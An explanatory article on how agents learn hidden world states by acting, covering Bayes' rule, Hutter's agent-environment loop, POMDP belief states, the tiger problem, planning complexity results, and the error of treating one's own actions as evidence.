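# Learning the state of a partly observed world by acting in it

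## How acting can reveal what cannot be seen

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays cards. Few agents see everything that matters. A poker player sees one hand and has to guess the others, and a doctor sees a fever and has to guess its cause. The world's hidden state is the set of facts that determine how the world will respond but that the agent does not observe directly.

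An agent can learn a good deal about a hidden state by acting and observing the result. Suppose a doctor suspects either a bacterium or a virus and prescribes an antibiotic. Antibiotics kill bacteria but not viruses, so if the fever breaks overnight, a bacterium becomes the better guess, though not a certainty, since some fevers break on their own. In general, the agent lists the possible states of the world, works out what result to expect from an action in each state, takes the action, and shifts confidence toward the states in which the actual result was more probable.

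The recipe leaves out two facts that cause most of the difficulty. The agent chooses its actions, which partly determine what evidence it gets, and it is itself a physical part of the world it is trying to learn about.

### The interaction loop

Computer scientist Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a simple model in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment is everything outside the agent that receives its actions and responds to them. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and usually a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, for every history. The environment determines the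 probability of each percept given the history and the newest action.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write a history as a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, with a for actions, e for percepts, π for the policy and ν for the environment. The probability that policy and environment together produce a given history of two cycles is then

π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

where the upright bar means "given". Longer histories add more factors of the same two sorts. The agent supplies the π factors. What it has to learn about the environment sits in the ν factors.

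This set-up has no explicit state. A percept may depend on the whole history, so something the agent did forty cycles ago can still affect the environment, and the agent will notice only when the effects appear in a percept. Hutter's other picture of the loop makes the hidden part easier to see. In it, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The contents of the environment's work tape can affect the next percept, but the agent observes only the percepts.

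### Bayes' rule

The rule for shifting confidence bears the name of Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject came out after his death. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E it reads

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls this term unfortunate. It is easy to misread because a hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be very improbable. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

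Conditionalizing means taking the posterior as one's new probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* requires E to state all of one's new evidence, which for an agent that acts includes the action it took. "The patient recovered" bears on the diagnosis differently depending on whether the doctor gave the antibiotic or nothing. So the likelihood an agent needs is the probability of the percept given the hypothesis, the history and the action it has just taken. The posterior from one cycle then becomes the prior for the next.

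### Alice and Everett

Bensinger (2014), a critic of Hutter's approach, gives a simple example of this in *Bridge Collapse*. Two machines, Alice (the agent) and Everett (the environment), exchange bits. Alice sends a 0 or a 1, Everett replies with a 0 or a 1, and they repeat. Alice starts with four hypotheses about the rule Everett follows and gives each a probability of 25%.

| Everett's rule | Reply to 0 | Reply to 1 | At the start | After Alice sends 1 and gets 1 | After Alice sends 1 and gets 0 |
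|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Invert | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 50% |

(The copy rule is about as plain as an environment gets. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use it as their simplest possible environment, with the returned bit serving as the reward.)

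Suppose Alice sends 1 and receives 1. This reply was certain under "always 1" and "copy", so both have a likelihood of 1. It was impossible under "always 0" and "invert", so both have a likelihood of 0. The overall probability of the reply was 25% + 25% = 50%. Bayes' rule therefore gives "always 1" and "copy" a posterior of 0.25 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 50% each, and the other two rules a posterior of 0.

Now suppose that Alice wants to receive 1s. If she sends 1 again, she will get a 1 under either surviving rule. If she sends 0, she will get a 1 only under "always 1", which she gives a 50% chance. So she keeps sending 1 and getting 1, and after a million rounds she still gives each rule 50%. Only sending a 0 would show her which rule is true, but she never has a reason to risk getting a 0 back.

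In the other branch, Alice sends 1 and receives 0, which leaves "always 0" and "invert" at 50% each. Sending 1 again would bring a 0 under both rules. Sending 0 would bring a 1 if the rule is "invert" and make no difference if it is "always 0", so she sends 0. If she receives a 1, she knows the rule is "invert" and sends 0 from then on. If she receives a 0, she knows the rule is "always 0", and it no longer matters what she sends. Either way she knows Everett's rule after two rounds, so she ends up better informed than if she had received a 1 in the first round.

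More data of the same sort would not have helped the lucky Alice, even if the replies had been noisy. Suppose one reply in ten arrives flipped. After Alice sends 1 and receives 1, the likelihood is 0.9 for "always 1" and "copy" and 0.1 for the other two rules, which gives posteriors of 45% each for the first pair and 5% each for the second. A second such round raises "always 1" and "copy" to a little over 49% each. Further rounds bring both closer to 50%, but they remain exactly equal because both rules give every reply to a 1 the same probability. Alice could distinguish them only by sending a 0.

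### Which evidence arrives

Alice's payoffs keep her from sending that 0, but different payoffs would make the neglected difference worth testing. Suppose she gains one point for each 1 she receives and, from the second round on, loses a quarter of a point for each 1 she sends. Sending 1 now nets 0.75 under either surviving rule. Sending 0 nets one point under "always 1" and nothing under "copy", or 0.5 on average, so a single trial of 0 loses a quarter of a point on average. But half the time, the trial shows her that she can avoid the deduction by sending 0, which saves a quarter of a point in every later round. This gives an average gain of one eighth of a point per round, which outweighs the trial's average loss if more than two rounds remain after it. Alice considers the two rules equally likely in both versions of the story, but only the new payoffs make it useful for her to know which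 one Everett follows.

An agent that seeks reward tests only the differences that affect its reward. This is true even of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent for environments it does not know in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as exploring where it expects the knowledge to be useful and stopping once it is certain enough. How well this works depends on how accurately the agent estimates what will be useful, and it makes that estimate with the beliefs it already has.

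Alice could still send a 0 in any later round, but some evidence is available only once. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display dark. Play mode keeps the display lit with digits and colours that follow a random rule the agent already knows and carry no information about the alarm. In both modes, the agent can tell if the alarm goes off.

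In the example, the prior probability that the alarm never rings is 50%. The other 50% is spread over possible delays, each half as likely as the delay one tick shorter. An agent that inspects becomes certain in one step whether the alarm will ever ring, but an agent that plays can learn only from the alarm's silence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "never" after n silent ticks is 1 ÷ (1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is two thirds after one tick and 99.9% after ten.

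For many purposes that would be nearly as good as inspecting, but it depends on a prior under which long delays are rare. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the worst case over all possible delays. By that measure the playing agent never does as well as the inspecting one, because a delay slightly longer than the silence so far would have produced the same silence. They also prove that an agent rewarded for surprise, meaning for receiving observations to which it had given a low probability, will always choose to play, because the display produces an endless series of small surprises, even though the agent learns nothing about the machine from them.

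### Three things an agent may not know

Alice's problem is unusually simple. Everett has no memory, so Alice only has to find a fixed rule, and she is right that it is one of four. Most agents face harder problems that require different methods.

An agent may know every rule of its world without knowing its present state. Suppose Everett has a single switch that is either up or down. Alice can send a 1 to flip it or a 0 to leave it alone. Everett then reports the new position, but he is wrong one time in ten. Alice knows all these rules but not the switch's position. To track it, she has to revise her probabilities twice each round, first to account for her own action and then to account for Everett's report.

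The rules may also be unknown, as they were in Bensinger's version. The distinction between rules and state is partly a matter of description. One could describe Everett's unknown rule as a dial with four settings that never moves, and call the setting a hidden state. But Alice would still need a list of the possible settings, and the true rule might not be on it. If Everett replies 1 in odd-numbered rounds and 0 in even-numbered ones, Alice could send 1 and get 1, then send 1 again and get 0. Both hypotheses that survived the first reply gave the second a probability of zero, so she can't update with Bayes' rule, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. An agent that must learn the rules needs a list of candidates that includes the true one, or something close to it. For AIXI, Hutter proposed a list of every computable environment.

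The last unknown is the agent's own place in the world, and the difficulty comes from the agent-environment loop itself. Hutter set out the loop in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and by 2003 was calling it the "cybernetic agent model". AIXI's defenders and critics both start from this model, in which agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Bensinger adopts the model's two machines, the agent Alice and the environment Everett, but objects that a real Everett could do more than send bits. It could damage Alice's work tape or destroy Alice herself.

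The defenders grant that the model leaves this out. Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and repeat a common comparison to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the assumption that agent and environment are cleanly separate is also typical of single-agent reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. The two sides disagree about how harmful the assumption is, and in particular about whether an agent that starts with it could still learn from ordinary percepts that some things in the world would destroy the agent.

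## Belief states: tracking a hidden state when the rules are known

Alice can keep track of Everett's switch because she knows how it works. Suppose she is 80% sure that the switch is up, and she sends a 1 to flip it. Before Everett replies, she should be 80% sure that it is down. Everett, who is right nine times in ten, then reports that it is up. The probability that the switch is up and he reports it correctly is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that it is down and he gets it wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So Alice's new probability for "up" is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. She ends up less than 90% sure because she had good reason to expect the opposite report.

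An agent's belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given its history. Alice's is now 69% up and 31% down. The standard model for this kind of tracking is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik studied in 1973 how to plan in it over a fixed number of steps. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried the model from operations research into artificial intelligence. In their version, a POMDP consists of

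- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions
- a finite set of observations
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has taken the world to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The agent knows everything on this list, but not which state the world is in. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An action from forty cycles ago can still matter, but only through its effect on the present state, for example if it lit a fuse that is still burning.

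### Predict, then correct

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s before it acts. The update has the same two steps as Alice's round with the switch. First, the agent predicts where its action will have taken the world. The world could have reached s′ from any earlier state, so the agent adds up all the routes:

P(s′ | b, a) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

Then it corrects this prediction with the observation. This is Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior and O(s′, a, o) as the likelihood:

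b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the same for every s′, so the agent computes the numerator for each state and then scales the results to add up to one.

### A walk down a corridor

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal, and the agent recognizes it on arrival. The other three cells look identical. The agent can try to move east or west, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves it one cell in the opposite direction. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, and it tries to move east twice without seeing the goal.

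| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction after seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after moving east again | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correction after seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

We can compute the first prediction one cell at a time. The agent is in cell 1 if it started in cell 1 or 2 and the move failed: 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.067. It is in cell 2 if it started in cell 1 and the move worked: 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300. It is in cell 3 if it started in cell 2 and the move worked, or started in cell 4 and the move failed: 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.333. It is in cell 4 if it started there and walked into the east wall: 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300.

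The agent then sees no goal. That observation is impossible in cell 3 and certain everywhere else, so the agent sets cell 3's probability to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.667. The second round works the same way. The four predicted probabilities are 0.1 × 0.100 + 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.055, 0.9 × 0.100 = 0.090, 0.9 × 0.450 + 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.450, and 0.9 × 0.450 = 0.405. The agent again sets cell 3's probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, now 0.550.

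After two moves the agent is 74% sure that it is at the east end, although all it has seen is the same blank cell twice. What the agent can infer from a blank view depends on how it moved. If it had stood still, a blank view would have left the three cells with a probability of one third each. If its first move had been west, the blank view would have made the probability 90% for cell 1 and 5% each for cells 2 and 4. A blank view had a probability of two thirds after either move, but after a move east it counts mainly against having started in cell 2, and after a move west it counts mainly against having started in cell 4.

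A third blank after a third move east would raise the probability of cell 4 to 85%, but no number of blanks will make the agent certain. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every ordinary cell keeps some probability because any move can fail.

### Why the belief state is enough

The agent in the corridor could throw away its record of moves and views after each update and keep only the four numbers. These numbers are its belief state, and they contain all the information the record holds about the present state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

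The argument is short. Suppose the agent remembers its entire history and wants the probability that it will observe o if it takes action a. By the rules of the POMDP, this is

P(o | history, a) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × P(s | history)

The history appears on the right-hand side only in the last factor, which is the belief state. So two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for the next observation, whatever the agent does. They also lead to the same updated belief state once the observation arrives, because the update uses only b, a and o. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Expected rewards depend on the state and the action, so they agree as well. An agent can therefore do as well as possible with a policy that depends only on its belief state.

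The argument holds only if T, O and the starting probabilities are correct. An agent with a wrong map of the corridor might learn something from its old records that its belief state had lost, such as that it keeps finding walls where the map has none.

With this result, the agent can treat its belief state as though it were a state of the world that it can observe. Each action leads from one belief state to another with known probabilities, and the reward for an action is its average over the states the agent considers possible. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may look strange, since the agent seems to earn it "for merely believing that it is in good states". But the agent can't choose its beliefs, because the update determines them. If the rules are correct, a 70% belief in a good state is right 70% of the time.

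Simplifying further by keeping only the most probable state can lead to worse actions, because it discards the remaining uncertainty. A robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor would have to pick a floor and act as though it knew. The better action may be one it would have no reason to take if it did know, such as reading a sign on the wall to find out which floor it is on.

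The corridor shows how much worse the simplification can make an agent's choices. After the first blank, cells 2 and 4 tie at 45%, and a move in either direction has a 45% chance of reaching the goal. If the agent goes east and misses, it is probably in cell 4, beside the goal, and a move west will then succeed 68% of the time. If it goes west and misses, it is probably in cell 1, two cells away. Over two moves, starting east reaches the goal 82% of the time and starting west only 49%. An agent that broke the tie by guessing could not see this difference. Moving east is better partly because the wall keeps the agent close to the goal and partly because a miss indicates which side of the goal it is on. The POMDP model does not separate actions that change the world from those that gather information, since most do some of both.

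### The tiger problem

In the best-known example of a POMDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through in detail, one action only gathers information. An agent stands before two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1 point. It then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

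At first, each side has a probability of 50%. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the left goes up to 85%. If it then hears it on the left again, Bayes' rule gives

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 = 97%

A third sound from the left would bring it to 99.5%. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so hearing left, right, left leaves the agent at 85%, the same as hearing left once. The two histories lead to the same belief state, so nothing in the future can depend on which one took place.

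With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 points on average. Listening loses 1 point and has no benefit on the last move, so opening the door is better when 110p − 100 is greater than −1, which means p is above 90%. Opening it loses 45 points on average when p is 50% and 6.5 when p is 85%, but gains about 6.7 when p is 97%.

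One sound is therefore not enough to act on. The value of information is the difference between what the agent can expect to earn if it decides after an observation and what it can expect if it decides without one. An observation is worth getting when this value exceeds the points spent to get it. When the agent's belief is at 50%, a single sound followed by a final move has no value, because the agent will decline to open a door whichever side the sound comes from. An agent that considered only one listen at a time would never start listening. But two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent then opens a door and earns 6.7 points on average. Otherwise it declines and loses 1 point. That averages 4.7 points, compared with −1 for an agent that has heard nothing, so the pair of sounds is worth 5.7 points, which is more than the 2 points spent on listening.

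The best policy also depends on the number of moves left. With two left, the agent should listen first, even if it is 97% sure where the tiger is, because the sound can help it choose its last move. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to spend its last move listening, with no chance to use what it heard. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same policy for three moves. With four or more, the agent should open a door at once if it is sure enough.

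For an agent that has unlimited time and values later rewards less than earlier ones, the computed policy is to keep listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the opposite door. The agent can follow this policy by keeping count, without calculating probabilities.

The agent does better to open a door at a lead of two than to wait for a lead of three, because each door leads to a new round and extra listening postpones every later prize. Waiting would raise the average result of opening a door from 6.7 points to 9.4, but it would also raise the average number of sounds from 2.7 to 4.2, and each listen loses 1 point. If the game ended with the first door, waiting would be better, with an average total of 9.4 − 4.2 = 5.2 points instead of 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0. Over repeated rounds, counting the move that opens the door and ignoring the discount on later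 rewards, the agent makes about 1.08 points per move if it stops at two and 0.98 if it stops at three. Another listen has to improve the expected result by more than the 1 point it loses, because it also uses up a move.

When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait for a lead of five. That takes about 15 sounds on average, more than five times as many as at 85% accuracy, and leaves the agent slightly less certain, at 96%.

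### What planning costs

Tracking a hidden state takes fairly little computation. With 1,000 states, an update takes at most about a million multiplications. Finding the best policy takes much more, because a plan has to give an action for every sequence of observations that might come up. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible sounds, so there are 27 plans for two moves, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

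Most of these plans are never the best choice, whatever the agent believes. The expected reward of a fixed plan is the average of its rewards in the different states, weighted by the probability the agent gives each state. Each plan is therefore a straight line on a graph of expected reward against the probability that the tiger is on the left. The agent needs only the plans whose lines are highest at some point on the graph, which are just five of the 27 two-move plans. The upper edge of the lines is high at both ends, where the agent is sure of the state, and low in the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues designed their planning algorithm to find the useful plans without listing all the others, and they report that it works well on small problems. In some problems, however, the number of useful plans itself grows very rapidly.

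No algorithm is likely to avoid this in general. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems need exponential time in the worst case. Later proofs extended the result to finding policies within a fixed distance of the best.

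With an infinite number of steps, some questions have no algorithm. One is whether any policy achieves at least a given value when later rewards count for less, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in their survey of earlier work in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. A long enough finite plan still comes as close to the best value as one likes, because rewards in the far future hardly count, but no algorithm can always determine on which side of an exact threshold the best value falls.

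These results concern the worst case, and people have used POMDPs with approximate planning to avoid aircraft collisions and to conserve tigers, which are hard to detect in Sumatra's forests. Golowich and colleagues wanted to know what makes the worst cases so hard. They noticed that in one of the 1987 hardness proofs the agent gets no observations about the hidden state, so they asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

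Their condition, observability, requires that for any two belief states, the probabilities of the next observation differ by at least some fraction γ of the difference between the belief states. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of one half. Listening for the tiger has a γ of 0.7, but opening a door has a γ of zero because it produces only random sounds. The corridor does not meet the condition because cells 1, 2 and 4 look the same.

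If a POMDP passes the test, old evidence soon stops mattering. Golowich and colleagues proved that an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs, but updates them correctly, will on average approach the right ones exponentially fast. It can therefore forget everything except its most recent actions and observations, pretend that all states were equally likely before that, and still act almost optimally. The length of memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. With S states, A actions, O observations, H steps and a permitted shortfall of ε, the planning time is at most

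H × (O × A)^(C × log(SH/ε) ÷ γ⁴)

where C is a constant. Such a running time is called quasipolynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. It is a statement about growth, however, and not a promise of speed. The proof guarantees only that one measure of the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, so the memory that it prescribes runs to trillions of steps.

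Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They turned such a formula into a POMDP made up of many trials. In each trial the world picks a clause at random, and the agent must set the variables to satisfy it. The observations usually reveal the clause, but in a small fraction of trials they give no information about it. If the formula has a solution, the agent can use it in every trial and never fail. If it has none, any assignment the agent chooses without knowing the clause violates at least one clause, which may be the one the world picked. With enough trials, every policy will probably fail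 at some point. A fast planner could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers accepted in 2022, held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Under that hypothesis, planning in observable POMDPs cannot take much less than quasipolynomial time.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof. So the lower bound for planning, as Golowich and colleagues stated it, no longer rules anything out.

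Their construction still implies that a polynomial-time planner would be a far bigger breakthrough than the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the hypothesis. It turns a formula with n variables into a POMDP whose size grows roughly like e to the power 2√(γn), so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in a time whose exponent grows like √n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n ÷ √(log n), which is only a little slower than n. For a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent would be about a thousand with the planner and several hundred thousand with OpenAI's algorithm. But a planner only slightly faster than quasipolynomial would no longer contradict anything that people have reason to believe.

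The refutation also does not provide a faster planner, because the construction turns formulas into planning problems, not planning problems into formulas. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. The PSPACE-hardness of planning in general does not depend on the hypothesis.

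Another of the 2022 results holds almost as stated. Golowich and colleagues showed that observability can't be replaced with the weaker condition that any two individual states produce noticeably different observations. In their counterexample, each clause of the 3-SAT formula corresponds to two hidden states that are easy to tell apart. But an agent that considers the two equally likely expects the same observations whichever clause it is, so it learns nothing about the clause. They stated this result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis as well, but here the POMDP is only polynomially larger than the formula. A sufficiently accurate polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and prove that P equals NP, which very few researchers expect.

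Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that quasipolynomial-time planning is possible under a weaker condition, which they call decodability. Every observable POMDP satisfies it, and so do some that are not observable. Decodability is also easier to check, because computing the best γ for a given POMDP is NP-hard in the worst case, while the corresponding number for decodability can be computed in polynomial time.

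## Is the agent's own action evidence about the world?

It is usually a mistake for an agent to treat its own recorded actions as evidence about the world, and doing so can leave it certain of something for which it has no evidence. The belief-state update uses the agent's action to predict what will happen next, but it contains no term for how likely the agent was to take that action. Other people's actions, however, often carry information. For example, a neighbour who leaves the house with an umbrella has probably seen the forecast.

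### Seeing and doing

The mistake is to confuse conditioning with intervening. Conditioning on an event means revising one's probabilities after observing it. Intervening means bringing the event about from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farm sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and the farmer's use of the sprinkler, and the rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement slippery.

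Suppose the dry season lasts half the year. The farmer runs the sprinkler on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days, and it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running should be 80% sure that it is the dry season and put the chance of rain at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. If the passer-by instead switches the sprinkler on, they learn nothing about the season, so the chance of rain stays at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 35%.

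The probability of any combination of the four facts is a product:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

Conditioning on the sprinkler keeps all four factors, while intervening on it removes only the second, because the season no longer determines whether the sprinkler runs. In the calculus Judea Pearl developed, do(x) denotes an intervention that sets a variable to x. Pearl (2001) explains that statistics can update the probabilities of events as long as the conditions that produce the data stay the same. Predicting the effect of an action also requires knowledge of the process that produces the data.

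### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, gives a very small example of an agent that gets this wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone records many rounds and fits a probabilistic model to them. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box the expert opens, and o is the result.

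The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model assigns each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Once the expert reaches for box 1, the model correctly assigns that box a 100% chance.

Now an agent uses the same model to choose a box, without knowing where the prize is. The model's prediction for the expert's move is 50% for each box, so an agent that follows it is in effect flipping a coin. Suppose the coin picks box 1. If the agent conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it gets

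P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

and is certain that box 1 holds the prize. If the coin had picked box 2, the agent would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct probability is ½, and half the time the agent will find a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The two ways of treating the action give different posteriors once the box is open. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the division by the total is not shown.

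Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened this box if the prize were in box θ. The table gives the agent's beliefs after it chooses box 1 and finds a frog.

| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing box 1, by conditioning | 100% | 0% |
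| After choosing box 1, by intervening | 50% | 50% |
| After finding the frog, by conditioning | undefined | undefined |
| After finding the frog, by intervening | 0% | 100% |

The deluded agent had given the frog a probability of zero, so when it observes the frog, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Alice had the same problem because Everett's true rule was not on her list. This agent had the true arrangement on its list but ruled it out because of a coin flip. The other agent learns from the frog where the prize is.

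Some methods choose actions by conditioning the model on a good outcome, which would not help here. This selects what the expert did in the rounds that went well, and every recorded round went well. The agent would therefore still choose between the two actions with equal probability, and it would still be certain of a prize.

The do-operator keeps everything that follows from an action and removes only the inference back to the action's usual causes. Suppose a host waits for the agent to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. Choosing box 1 makes it certain that the prize is there, and the do-operator gives 100%. To apply the operator, the agent has to know which way the causation runs. It can't learn this from the recordings, because under both the expert and the host, every record shows the prize in the chosen box, and each box is chosen half the time.

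### A delusion that survives failure

In the frog example, a single bad result exposes the error, but the delusion can last when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that does not know which machine is best then imitates the expert for 20 rounds.

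In two of the three runs shown for the conditioning agent, it mostly pulled a machine that wasn't the best. In one of these it pulled machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. The intervening agent tried more machines early on, and in each of its three runs it chose the best machine in eight or nine of the last ten rounds.

Bad results did not help the first agent because it treated its own pull of a machine as stronger evidence for that machine than a failure was against it. The expert pulls machine 3 with a probability of 0.6 if it is the best and 0.1 if another machine is. An agent that conditions on its own pull as if the expert had made it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3, against any one of the others, by six. A failure has a probability of 0.25 for the best machine and 0.75 for any other, so if the machine fails to pay, the agent divides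 those odds by three. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, and a successful one multiplies them by 18.

By the end of that run, the conditioning agent's odds were about 31 billion to one in favour of machine 3 over the machine that was actually best. Based on the payouts alone, the odds would have been about 20,000 to one in favour of the best machine.

### Why the agent's choice cancels

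The do-operator may look like an exception to Bayes' rule, but an agent that knows how it makes its choices can get the same answer by ordinary conditioning. The probability of a history is a product of π factors from the agent's policy and ν factors from the environment. To compare two hypotheses about the environment, the agent computes this product for each. The ν factors differ from one hypothesis to the other, but the π factors don't. The agent chooses on the basis of its history, without knowing which hypothesis is true, so its probability of taking a given action after a given history is the same under both. The π factors cancel when the agent divides by the total. For a history of two cycles, what remains is

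ν(e||a) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

and so on for longer histories. This is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e when the actions a are supplied from outside. It serves as the likelihood of ν in Bayes' rule.

In the box example, the agent picked box 1 by a coin flip, so the chance of that pick was 50% wherever the prize was. If the agent conditions on its pick using that likelihood instead of P(a | θ), each box still has a 50% chance of holding the prize. The delusion comes from using the expert's probabilities for a choice the expert did not make.

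The double bar in ν(e||a) distinguishes it from an ordinary conditional probability, in which later actions would count as evidence about earlier percepts. Suppose Everett flips a fair coin for each reply, and Alice always sends back the bit she last received. Anyone who knows this and sees her send a 0 in the second round can be certain that Everett's first reply was a 0. But ν(e||a) gives that reply a probability of one half, because Everett's coin did not depend on what Alice would do next.

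Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, explain the principle with a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate the next data point. She would never add the simulated point to her data, since it only reflects what she already believes. But suppose the source of the data receives the simulated point, and its next output depends on it. Now she needs the point to interpret that output. She can treat the point as an intervention, which means she conditions on it when computing the likelihood of the output but includes no likelihood term for the point itself.

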